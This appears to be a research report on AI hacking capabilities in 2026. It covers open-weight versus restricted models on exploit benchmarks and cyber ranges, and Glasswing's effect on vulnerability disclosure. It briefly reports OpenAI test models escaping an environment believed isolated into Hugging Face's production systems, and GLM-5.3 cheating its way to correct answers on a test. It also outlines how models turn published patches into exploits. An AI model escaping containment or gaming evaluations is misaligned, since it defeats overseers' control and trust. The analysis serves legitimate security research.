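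ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests a narrower skill. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a known flaw and its fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. All 41 flaws are in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The score is the percentage of available goals the model reaches, including intermediate ones such as making V8 crash. The last and most severe goal is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. A model can therefore score 30% without finishing an exploit. ExploitGym, a larger academic benchmark, has 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and measures how many working exploits a model builds.

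Both benchmarks start from flaws that someone has already found. Scoring a model's search for unknown flaws is harder because nobody knows how many a program contains.

### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3

In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos Preview could solve 73% of its expert-level exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Mosk notes that it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

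By the end of the month, GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But ten attempts are too few to reliably distinguish two successes from three, and Mythos Preview was also improving. In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

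In July, CAISI published scores for four models on ExploitBench and on a set of difficult hacking puzzles. The one open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable of its kind when it came out in June.

| Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench score | Hacking puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted organisations | 57.2% | 65.6% |
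| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone who can run it | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the puzzles but produced fewer working exploits on ExploitGym, 120 compared with 157. The two models were level on other benchmarks that sceptics had cited, but Epoch AI found that both had nearly reached the maximum score on some of these, which left little room for a difference to show.

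GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. However, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that evaluations by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep put GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at finding vulnerabilities. Restriction therefore seemed to preserve a larger lead in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not achieve a full exploit, meaning arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed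 the whole attack once in ten attempts.

These scores are less exact than they look. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier, so a gap of two or three points means little. That variation is much too small to explain the 20-to-0 result.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may explain the result. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the answers of American models, those answers probably contained few complete exploits, because the public versions refuse most such work. Restricting a model would then slow rival developers as well as attackers. This is still a hypothesis, and Z.ai overcame the obstacle, whatever it was, within about a month.

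The evaluators also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do, which makes the comparison right for vetted users who get a model with few restrictions. The public gets the same models with safeguards on, and in that setting GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of OpenAI's advanced requests. The open-weight GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. A weaker open-weight model may therefore already be more useful to someone without approval.

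### Counting the lag in months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag by matching each open-weight model to an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between their releases. The lag fell from mostly six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months in July 2026. CAISI independently judged GLM-5.2's security skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. The table adds AISI's newest comparison, from December.

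| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Short exercises | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Short exercises | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 (weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Three newer ranges | About 5 months |

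The July estimate had an important weakness because the closed models it used for comparison all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest advances AISI had recorded. AISI warned that open-weight models might not match those advances on the same schedule, and Kimi K3's failure to finish any exploit seemed to support the warning.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but withheld the weights for another two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The jyn.dev blog post *a year to fix security* gives the model's ExploitBench score as 54.4%, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the two models were also close in Anthropic's own tests. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced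 cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a free competitor as dangerous, but with this statement it also conceded that the head start it had given Glasswing's members was over. That head start lasted less than five months, counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

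GLM-5.3 may be somewhat weaker than its scores suggest. The AI security company Irregular saw it succeed at multi-stage attacks, but Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that some of its correct answers in a separate evaluation came from breaking the rules of the test. An answer obtained by cheating is weak evidence that the model could break into a real system, even though a criminal wouldn't care about the rules.

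Epoch AI estimates a slightly longer lag. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined several benchmarks into one index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Such estimates depend partly on when they are made, because the best open-weight model falls a day further behind each day until the next one comes out. Measuring the lag on the model's release date therefore gives the shortest estimate.

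The newest evidence, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which concludes that the gap "has broadly held". Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a full attack on one new range in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Kimi K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, but neither model could complete the hardest range.

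*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. This may have made the model worse at tasks like those in ExploitBench, but evidently didn't stop it from attacking a simulated network. The lag therefore depends partly on decisions by the developers of open-weight models, who could choose to make it longer.

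Open-weight models can stay a steady number of months behind closed ones without narrowing the gap in skill. In CAISI's July report, the best closed model was 36 points ahead of the best open one on ExploitBench. According to jyn.dev, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100%, which puts it about 46 points ahead of GLM-5.3. The evaluators may have run the test differently, but the comparison gives no sign that the gap has narrowed. Because 100% is the maximum score, ExploitBench can no longer measure the full lead of the best models.

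Open-weight models are cheaper to use. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 for each task it could reliably solve and Opus 4.6 about $15. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Someone with little money can therefore afford many more attempts, though at an older level of skill. This helps when each attempt has some chance of success, but not when the task is beyond the model, as arbitrary code execution in V8 seems to have been for Kimi K3.

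### Why published fixes need less skill

A five-month lag matters a great deal in the search for new flaws, because vendors may have fixed many of the easier ones by the time others get an equally good model.

Published fixes show attackers where the flaws are. An attacker can succeed with a weaker model than the defender's if it can turn some of the available fixes into exploits before users install them. New fixes appear all the time, and a restricted model that finds thousands of flaws leads to more of them. The head start of restricted models can therefore create opportunities for people with weaker ones.

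*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. The researchers gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the time limit for each was 48 hours, though the fastest attempt took 12. If a victim visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. The researchers worked offline and attacked no real users.

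The $1,000 covers only the final attack on each version. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic copy of the environment, which is at least about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A criminal group that had already done the preparation would pay close to $1,000 per version, but a beginner would have to do much of the preparation first.

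The fixes alone were not always enough, because the attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also depended on a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on 27 October, so similar attacks on Firefox should now be harder. The researchers spent about another $100,000 trying and failing to attack Chrome in the same way. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded.

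Restricted models had already shown the same skill. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working exploits for 8 of them. It also built complete exploits from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. These results are not comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six because the tests used different units and standards of success. Anthropic counted individual fixes and required the exploit to run code of the attacker's choosing. Epoch AI counted whole versions of Firefox, each of which can contain many fixes, and accepted exploits that only read a file. The results suggest that by October an open-weight model could perform a task useful to attackers that had recently required either a restricted model or considerable expertise.

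Ament and colleagues' result suggests that vendors can't count on open-weight models' lag behind restricted ones to protect users during the patch gap, at least for open-source software whose fixes anyone can read. They make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

### Networks without defenders

The cyber ranges probably make models look more dangerous than they are. Nobody is watching the network in The Last Ones, so a model can set off any number of alarms without consequences. On a real network, the noisiness that the NCSC observed in AI attacks could end an attack early. The model also starts with access that a real attacker would have to obtain, and the designers made sure that a route to the end exists, which may not be true of a real network.

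A small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. If a security team had a 5% chance of stopping the intruder at each of the 32 steps, about 19% of attacks that would otherwise succeed would get through. A model that completes the range in six attempts out of ten would then succeed about 12% of the time. The 5% is an invented figure. A good team might do much better, while a neglected network might have nobody watching.

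For this reason, AISI could not say in April whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems (Quinn, *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*). Its newer ranges partly address this question by including basic protections such as continuously running antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 got past these protections in some attempts. Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 each (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). If failed attempts cost the same, each success would cost about $140 at a success rate of three in ten. Antivirus software is still a much weaker defence than a team of people who can cut off a machine when it behaves strangely.

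In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its strongest models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the models reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face fended off the attack, but according to The Decoder this took considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. The accident suggests that strong models can get into a professionally run network and that alert defenders can still stop them. It is also one example of open-weight models helping a defender on short notice.

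Other features of the tests make open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best out of them, and it limited how long each attempt could run. An attacker can also choose among thousands of companies and needs only one with poor defences. The scores are still useful for estimating the lag, since the same artificial conditions apply to open and closed models, but three successes in ten do not imply a 30% chance of breaking into a particular bank.

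### Anthropic's forecast and the next comparison

In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or roughly 8 to 14 months after it announced the model. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, which would have put the first open-weight equivalent between August and November. GLM-5.3 arrived at the early end of that range, less than three months after Anthropic's forecast.

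Anthropic was therefore too cautious about when the first such model would become freely available, the date that matters most to an attacker. It may still be right about "many" companies. By early December, evaluators had placed the open-weight models of only two developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, near the level of Anthropic's Mythos models. The launch partners' head start was a little longer than the release dates suggest, because some of them had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

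The evidence so far suggests that restricted models are a few months ahead of open-weight ones, and companies renew that lead each time they release a stronger restricted model. People with only open-weight models are therefore always behind in the search for new flaws, but they can still exploit the flaws that published fixes reveal.

The current restricted models offer a good test of whether this pattern will last. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber both date from November 2026, so if the lag remains four to seven months, open-weight equivalents should appear between March and June 2027. If none had appeared by the end of 2027, the case for a lasting advantage for restricted models would be much stronger. The comparison would need benchmarks harder than ExploitBench, as well as cyber ranges in which people try to stop the attack. It would also need a direct test of finding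 new flaws, in which evaluators give open and restricted models the same budget and the same unexamined code, and keep the results secret until both have finished.

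## What early access did to software firms, outside researchers and attackers

Supporters of Project Glasswing expected its members to remove flaws before attackers found them. Critics expected it to strengthen large vendors and weaken other firms and outside researchers. Both could be right, but for months the debate relied mostly on figures that Anthropic and its partners published about themselves. In November 2026, Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, tested both predictions against the public record of flaws. The members published far more flaws than before, but it is less clear how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview, and whether it prevented any attacks.

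### Comparing two changes

Other firms' numbers were rising too, so counting the members' flaws before and after April would be misleading. Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that received something new with the change over the same months in a group that did not. If the first group would otherwise have changed as much as the second, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the new thing.

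The first group is the 13 Glasswing firms. The second is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's terms bar them from using any of its models. The comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

The average Glasswing firm published about 29 flaws a month in the first six months and about 116 a month in the second six, four times as many. The Chinese firms' combined total rose 23%, from 157 a month to 193. Dividing the fourfold increase by 1.23 suggests that the Glasswing firms published a little over three times as many flaws in the second six months as they would have if their numbers had grown at the Chinese firms' rate.

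Mosk's main estimate is lower. It comes from this equation:

$$\log(1+N_{it}) = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta\,(\text{Glasswing}_i \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

N is the number of flaws in firm i's products that became public in month t. α is each firm's usual level, which accounts for differences such as Microsoft always publishing more than Lenovo. δ covers whatever affected every firm in a given month, and ε is the remaining noise. Glasswing × Post equals 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it received access (April, or May for IBM) and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth at firms with access. The logarithm lets us compare growth in percentages, which is fairer when one group is so much larger. Adding 1 keeps months without flaws in the calculation, since zero has no logarithm.

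Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which after reversing the logarithm is a factor of about 2.2, or a rise of about 120%. For a firm that used to publish 29 flaws a month, that means about 36 more a month. The uncertainty is large because there are only 13 firms, and most of the methods Mosk tried give a range from roughly 40% to 240%. Still, a rise this consistent across the firms would be very unlikely if access had made no difference (p = 0.002). The effect disappears when Mosk repeats the analysis with the launch date set a year earlier.

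The equation gives a smaller increase than the simple totals because it counts every firm equally, while Google and Microsoft account for about 70% of the members' increase. Giving more weight to firms with many flaws puts the rise at about 210%. The table shows how much individual firms differed.

| Firm | Group | Flaws per month, January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
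|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Glasswing | 70.0 | 267.0 | 671.0 |
| Microsoft | Glasswing | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
| Apple | Glasswing | 56.3 | 59.0 | 128.8 |
| Cisco | Glasswing | 27.8 | 29.5 | 74.8 |
| Linux Foundation | Glasswing | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Oracle | Other non-Chinese | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |
| Adobe | Other non-Chinese | 64.1 | 52.5 | 143.8 |
| Intel | Other non-Chinese | 25.5 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
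| Tenda | Chinese | 41.5 | 49.0 | 29.8 |
| Huawei | Chinese | 18.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

Apple and Cisco barely changed in the first two months, and the Linux Foundation hardly changed at all. Oracle was not a launch partner, yet by the summer it was publishing more flaws than any Glasswing firm.

### A closer comparison, with less certainty

The Chinese firms are a good comparison group in that none of them could join Glasswing, but they otherwise differ greatly from its members. The 27 best-known ones each publish about five flaws a month, and Chinese rules require vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days. If the government had quietly restricted publication in April, the Chinese numbers would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, and independent issuers,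 which don't need a vendor's cooperation, still published about 60% of the total. Neither figure includes flaws that never reached a public database.

A more serious problem is that the Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allows for a separate jump at the Glasswing firms from February, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls from about 120% to about 63%. The lower figure may understate the effect, because many launch partners were using Mythos by March, and the jump from February includes whatever they found with it in March.

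Mosk therefore makes a second comparison, with 26 large non-Chinese firms that were not Glasswing members at the launch but could use the same public models as the members. They include Oracle, Adobe, Intel, several security companies and five banks. Against this group, the estimated rise is only about 40% (β = 0.339). The usual margin of error runs from a slight fall to about a doubling, although the test that treats each Glasswing firm separately gives somewhat stronger evidence of a rise (p = 0.031).

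This comparison covers only the two months after the launch. It stops in May 2026 because Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations on 2 June without naming them, and some of the 26 may have been among them. The early effect was also modest in the comparison with the Chinese firms. Measured from February, the monthly coefficients for the first two months of access were 0.24 and 0.52, and they later rose as high as 1.06. Much of the difference between 40% and 120% may therefore come from the length of the comparison. These data can't show whether the gap between the members and their Western rivals would have kept growing over the summer.

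The 40% may also be too low, because any comparison firms that had Mythos Preview would make the model's effect look smaller than it was. At the launch, Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that it did not name. In a May update, Anthropic mentioned that one partner, Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and described Oracle as finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Cloudflare is one of Mosk's 26 comparison firms. It published no flaws in April or May, so it hardly affects the result by itself, but other firms in the group may also have had the model.

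The 40% figure better measures what early access added, in its first two months, to the tools that every large Western firm could already buy. The 120% figure measures the gap that had opened by September between the chosen American firms and firms that could not use American models at all. The 120% is more relevant to a government in a country that Anthropic excludes, and the 40% is more relevant to a European software company.

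### More discovery or more publication?

A count of published flaws can rise because a firm finds more or because it decides to publish more, for example by releasing a backlog of old reports. To check for a backlog, Mosk measures the time between an issuer reserving a CVE number and publishing the record. At the Glasswing firms, the median wait fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change, which makes a backlog unlikely. But a vendor that finds its own flaw may reserve a number only when the fix is ready, so the shorter wait doesn't prove that the whole process became faster.

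The extra flaws included kinds that are harder for models to check. Memory-safety flaws rose by about 90% relative to the Chinese firms, and other flaws by about 116%. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, about doubled. Flaws that could do the most damage rose the most, by about 150%, or 23 more a month for each firm.

Google's Chrome browser team fixed 1,072 security bugs in two consecutive versions, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. This supports the view that the firms really were finding more bugs, because a new habit of publishing records can't explain a rise in repairs.

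It is harder to say which model found the bugs. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) doesn't mention Mythos. In early 2026, the Chrome team had built a search agent on Google's own Gemini models, and it found a bug that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. The team later adapted the agent to work with other models, including open-weight ones. Bawa's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026) attributes a rise in security bugs to AI, and the quarter it covers ended a week before Glasswing's launch.

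Chrome's advisories credited Google itself with a handful of flaws in early April and with 100 on 5 May, according to SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI*. Other Glasswing members had alternatives too. CyberScoop notes that Microsoft unveiled its own system for finding flaws, MDASH, in May, the same month as OpenAI's Daybreak. Some of these firms would probably have published more flaws in 2026 even without Glasswing. Excluding Google lowers Mosk's estimate of the rise only from 120% to about 100%, so the result doesn't depend on Google, but it may still include the effect of other firms' own tools.

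### An independent count

Epoch AI uses a simpler count, the total number of high- and critical-severity CVEs that 21 large vendors and open-source projects publish. Its *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), from 2 July, put June's total at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the announcement of Mythos Preview. An update (Epoch AI, 2026) raised June's total to about 1,550 and put July's at about 2,500. It also revised the pre-announcement record from 440 to 490, so July's total was about five times that record.

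This confirms that the surge was large and began around the time of the launch, but doesn't show what caused it. The 21 organisations include Glasswing firms as well as Oracle, Adobe, Intel and Mozilla, and Epoch AI warns that people may simply have become more interested in looking for bugs.

*Cyber vulnerabilities* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives monthly totals for every CVE issuer, which help to separate two stages in the rise. Serious flaws rose from 1,905 in February to 2,926 in March. The 21 large organisations published at most about 490 of March's total, so more than half of the increase came from other issuers, before the launch and probably without much help from Mythos. From March to July the large organisations added at least 2,000 serious flaws a month, while all other issuers together added at most about 500. The first stage looks like the effect of public models on software in general.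 The second is consistent with Mosk's finding that large firms with special access pulled ahead, but Oracle's surge could explain it just as well.

The rise continued into November, when all issuers together published 17,223 flaws of every severity, compared with about 4,000 in an average month of 2025. By then, far more people had access to strong models.

Published flaws are also only a small part of what Glasswing's members found. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the project uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. All issuers worldwide published about 30,000 CVEs in those four months. Some of the 129,000 were presumably still unfixed, and many may never get a CVE because they are in systems that only their owner runs. These reasons may explain why Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs but published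 only about one flaw a month over the summer. Mosk accepts that the estimates are a lower bound on how much access increased discovery.

The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced only 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in the year to early November. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra flaws every month at the 13 Glasswing firms alone. The two figures are compatible because VulnCheck counts only flaws with a visible link to Anthropic. If Microsoft's staff find a flaw with Mythos and publish it under Microsoft's name, Mosk's count includes it and VulnCheck's probably doesn't. VulnCheck's figure is a fair reply to Anthropic's claims about the flaws it has found in other people's code, but it is little help in estimating how many the members found in their own.

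### Who found the extra flaws

If Mythos caused the rise, the firms' own security teams should have found most of the extra flaws, since outside researchers didn't have the model. The table gives the average number of flaws per Glasswing firm per month.

| Who found the flaw | October 2025 to March 2026 | April to September 2026 | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own team | 3.9 | 31.9 | 32% |
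| Other organisations or projects | 7.0 | 21.2 | 16% |
| Individual researchers | 10.9 | 32.8 | 25% |
| Unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 | 26% |
| All | 29.2 | 115.5 | 100% |

The number of flaws the firms found themselves grew eightfold, which is the best evidence that access to the model helped. But outsiders' reports roughly tripled and accounted for more of the increase than the firms' own finds. If Mosk also counts flaws that vendors' advisories list without crediting anyone as internal, the firms' share of the increase rises to about two fifths, roughly level with the outsiders' share.

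This weakens the link between the 120% figure and Mythos. The equation attributes all of the members' extra growth to access, even the part that came from reports by people without it. A firm with a strong model might process and publish outside reports faster. A simpler explanation is that people with public models searched well-known American products more than Chinese ones. The comparison is weakest for internal finds, because the Chinese firms' records credit almost no finds to their own staff, before or after the launch.

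Vendors' own teams still found a growing share of the flaws in their products, rising from about 18% to about 37% of flaws with a known finder. Outsiders therefore knew of a flaw in Windows or Chrome before the vendor in a smaller share of cases, though the number of such cases did not fall, since outsiders were reporting more flaws than ever.

Most of the growth in outside reports came from newcomers, whom Mosk defines as researchers without a credit in 2024. The number of flaws found only by newcomers quadrupled, while the number with at least one established finder roughly doubled. Some newcomers were company teams, and some earned their first credit in 2025, before the strongest models existed, so not all were beginners using chatbots.

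Public AI models are nevertheless the most likely explanation for so many new names. Google reports that by March 2026 Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, though bug reports are not confirmed flaws. The increase began before Glasswing launched. Google responded by changing its reward programme to favour reports that add to what its own teams find. According to Bawa, the Chrome team also published a file of instructions that outside researchers can give to their AI agents to help them find more relevant bugs.

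These newcomers are better evidence for the levelling view than any single demonstration, because they found flaws in some of the world's most closely examined software while competing with internal teams that had a stronger model.

### Specialists who looked elsewhere

Mosk followed 7,237 established outside researchers, each with at least one credit in 2024, from January 2025 to September 2026, and calculated how much of each person's 2024 work concerned Glasswing firms' products. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on those products reported 57% fewer flaws in them, relative to a researcher who had never worked on them. The specialist also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' products.

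A fall of 57% and a tripling of outside reports can both be true because they describe different people. Suppose ten specialists report ten flaws to a firm in one year and four the next, while newcomers report 26 in the second year. Outside reports triple, from 10 to 30, even though the specialists' reports fall by more than half. The 57% also measures the specialists' decline relative to other established researchers. If those other researchers began to look at Glasswing firms' products, the specialists' own reports fell by less than 57%. This may explain how the number of flaws found by established researchers could double at the same time.

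The change is small in absolute terms. Before the launch, the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on Glasswing firms' products averaged about one reported flaw a year each in those products. A 57% fall means about one fewer per researcher every two years. But many of them rarely find anything, and a few prolific researchers may have lost much more.

Some of the decline may be unrelated to Mythos. The specialists' finds in Glasswing firms' products were already falling during 2025, relative to those of other researchers. Researchers classed as specialists because of a good year will also tend to do less well afterwards. Mosk measures specialisation in 2024 to limit this problem, but concedes that part of the fall may continue the earlier trend.

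Mosk also concludes that the specialists did not leave the market, because they were credited with a flaw in about as many months as before. This is weak evidence over such a short period, since even before the launch each specialist was credited in only about one month in fifteen on average, and six months without a credit was normal. The margin of error is wide enough to include a fall of more than a quarter in how often they were active. Credits also don't measure effort, so someone who now works twice as long for each flaw looks just as productive.

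The specialists' move to other code could make those products safer, and Mosk suggests that some of the benefit of Mythos spread this way. That benefit seems modest. Based on pre-launch averages, the rise in finds elsewhere comes to about one extra flaw per specialist every three years, or a few hundred a year for all 981 specialists, spread over thousands of vendors. Their total output may also have risen, but that estimate is statistically weak.

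### Why attackers exploited a smaller share

Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The share they exploited within three months, 1.9% before the launch, also fell by about two thirds relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms. These declines are not enough to conclude that early access prevented most attacks.

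The number of exploited flaws doesn't support that conclusion. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The exploited share fell because the firms published more flaws in total, an effect called dilution. Suppose a group of firms publishes 350 flaws a month and attackers exploit seven of them, or 2%. A new model then finds another 350 flaws that no attacker knew about. Attackers still exploit the same seven, but these are now only 1% of the 700 published.

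If the model had instead found three of the seven first, the attackers would have exploited only four, or about 0.6% of 700. The share falls in both cases, so only the number exploited can show whether the model prevented attacks.

The share of flaws that attackers used as zero-days, which fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms, is especially misleading. Firms often learn of a zero-day because someone detects an attack, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code has usually not been used in one. Adding thousands of such flaws to the total lowers the share almost automatically.

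These results don't rule out that early access prevented some attacks. The Glasswing firms together have only about four zero-days a month, and before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the ones they used between April and September. The estimates are also very imprecise. For flaws exploited within three months, the margin of error runs from a fall of two thirds to a rise of more than a third. The data on Chinese firms are even less informative, because outsiders are slow to detect attacks on their products. For the median flaw, the first evidence of exploitation appeared 175 days after publication for the Chinese firms and on the day of publication for the Glasswing firms.

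The results are stronger evidence against the opposite fear, that publishing so many flaws would help attackers. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of disclosures. The new flaws also scored no lower than the old ones on a widely used measure of how likely a flaw is to be exploited. Attackers apparently had more good opportunities but did not exploit more flaws within three months. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited capacity and choosing the most profitable targets.

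That limit may not last. The comparison with the large non-Chinese firms covers flaws published up to May. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can turn published fixes into working attacks, was released months later.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found a similar pattern across all vendors. In the first half of 2026, attackers began exploiting about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, while the number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could trace to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Garrity works for VulnCheck, whose catalogue is one of Mosk's two sources on attacks, so the two analyses are only partly independent.

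Garrity also found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers were not exploiting many more flaws soon after publication, but they may have been exploiting the rest sooner than before. Old flaws also remain useful to them. Cisco Talos (2026), the research arm of a Glasswing firm, found that about 24% of the flaws it was tracking dated from 2024 or earlier.

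### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The simplest improvement would be for Anthropic to give researchers the admission dates of all Glasswing members. Researchers could then compare similar Western firms that joined in April, in June and later, and would no longer have to guess which of the 26 comparison firms already had access. If vendors also recorded which tool found each flaw, researchers could separate the effect of Mythos from that of Gemini or MDASH.

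Chinese firms have been able to download GLM-5.3, which comes close to Mythos Preview, since the end of August. If access to a strong model explains most of the gap, their disclosures should rise sharply from the autumn of 2026 and the gap should narrow. If the gap stays wide, money, staff and rules about publication probably matter more than the model. A surge like Google's would be easy to notice, but China's disclosure rules would make a small rise hard to interpret.

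Measuring how much vendors' own teams are displacing outside researchers would require the vendors' records of every outside report, including those they rejected as duplicates. If vendors were rejecting a growing number of reports because their own teams had already found the flaws, that would be direct evidence of displacement.

The effect on attacks will take longer to judge. At four zero-days a month, the Glasswing firms would expect about 24 in six months, and chance alone could easily move that total by ten in either direction. A real fall of a quarter, or six zero-days, would be indistinguishable from chance. Over two years they would expect 96, give or take about 20 due to chance, so a fall of a quarter would be just large enough to detect. It would be evidence that early access reduced attacks only if similar firms without access saw no such fall.

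## What happens to independent researchers' income and standing

Bug bounty companies expect AI to make outside researchers more productive. Others expect vendors to need those researchers less, because vendors can run the same models on their own code. In 2026 some programmes paid out more than ever, but more people shared the money, and several programmes cut their rewards or stopped paying.

### Payment for the first report only

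A bounty programme normally pays only for the first valid report of a flaw, however much work went into later ones. A researcher's income therefore depends on how many other people are searching the same code.

Suppose n people search a program, each has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, and everyone who finds it is equally likely to be first. The chance that somebody finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and each person has an equal share of that chance. With a bounty of B, each person's expected income from the flaw is:

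$$E = B \times \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{n}$$

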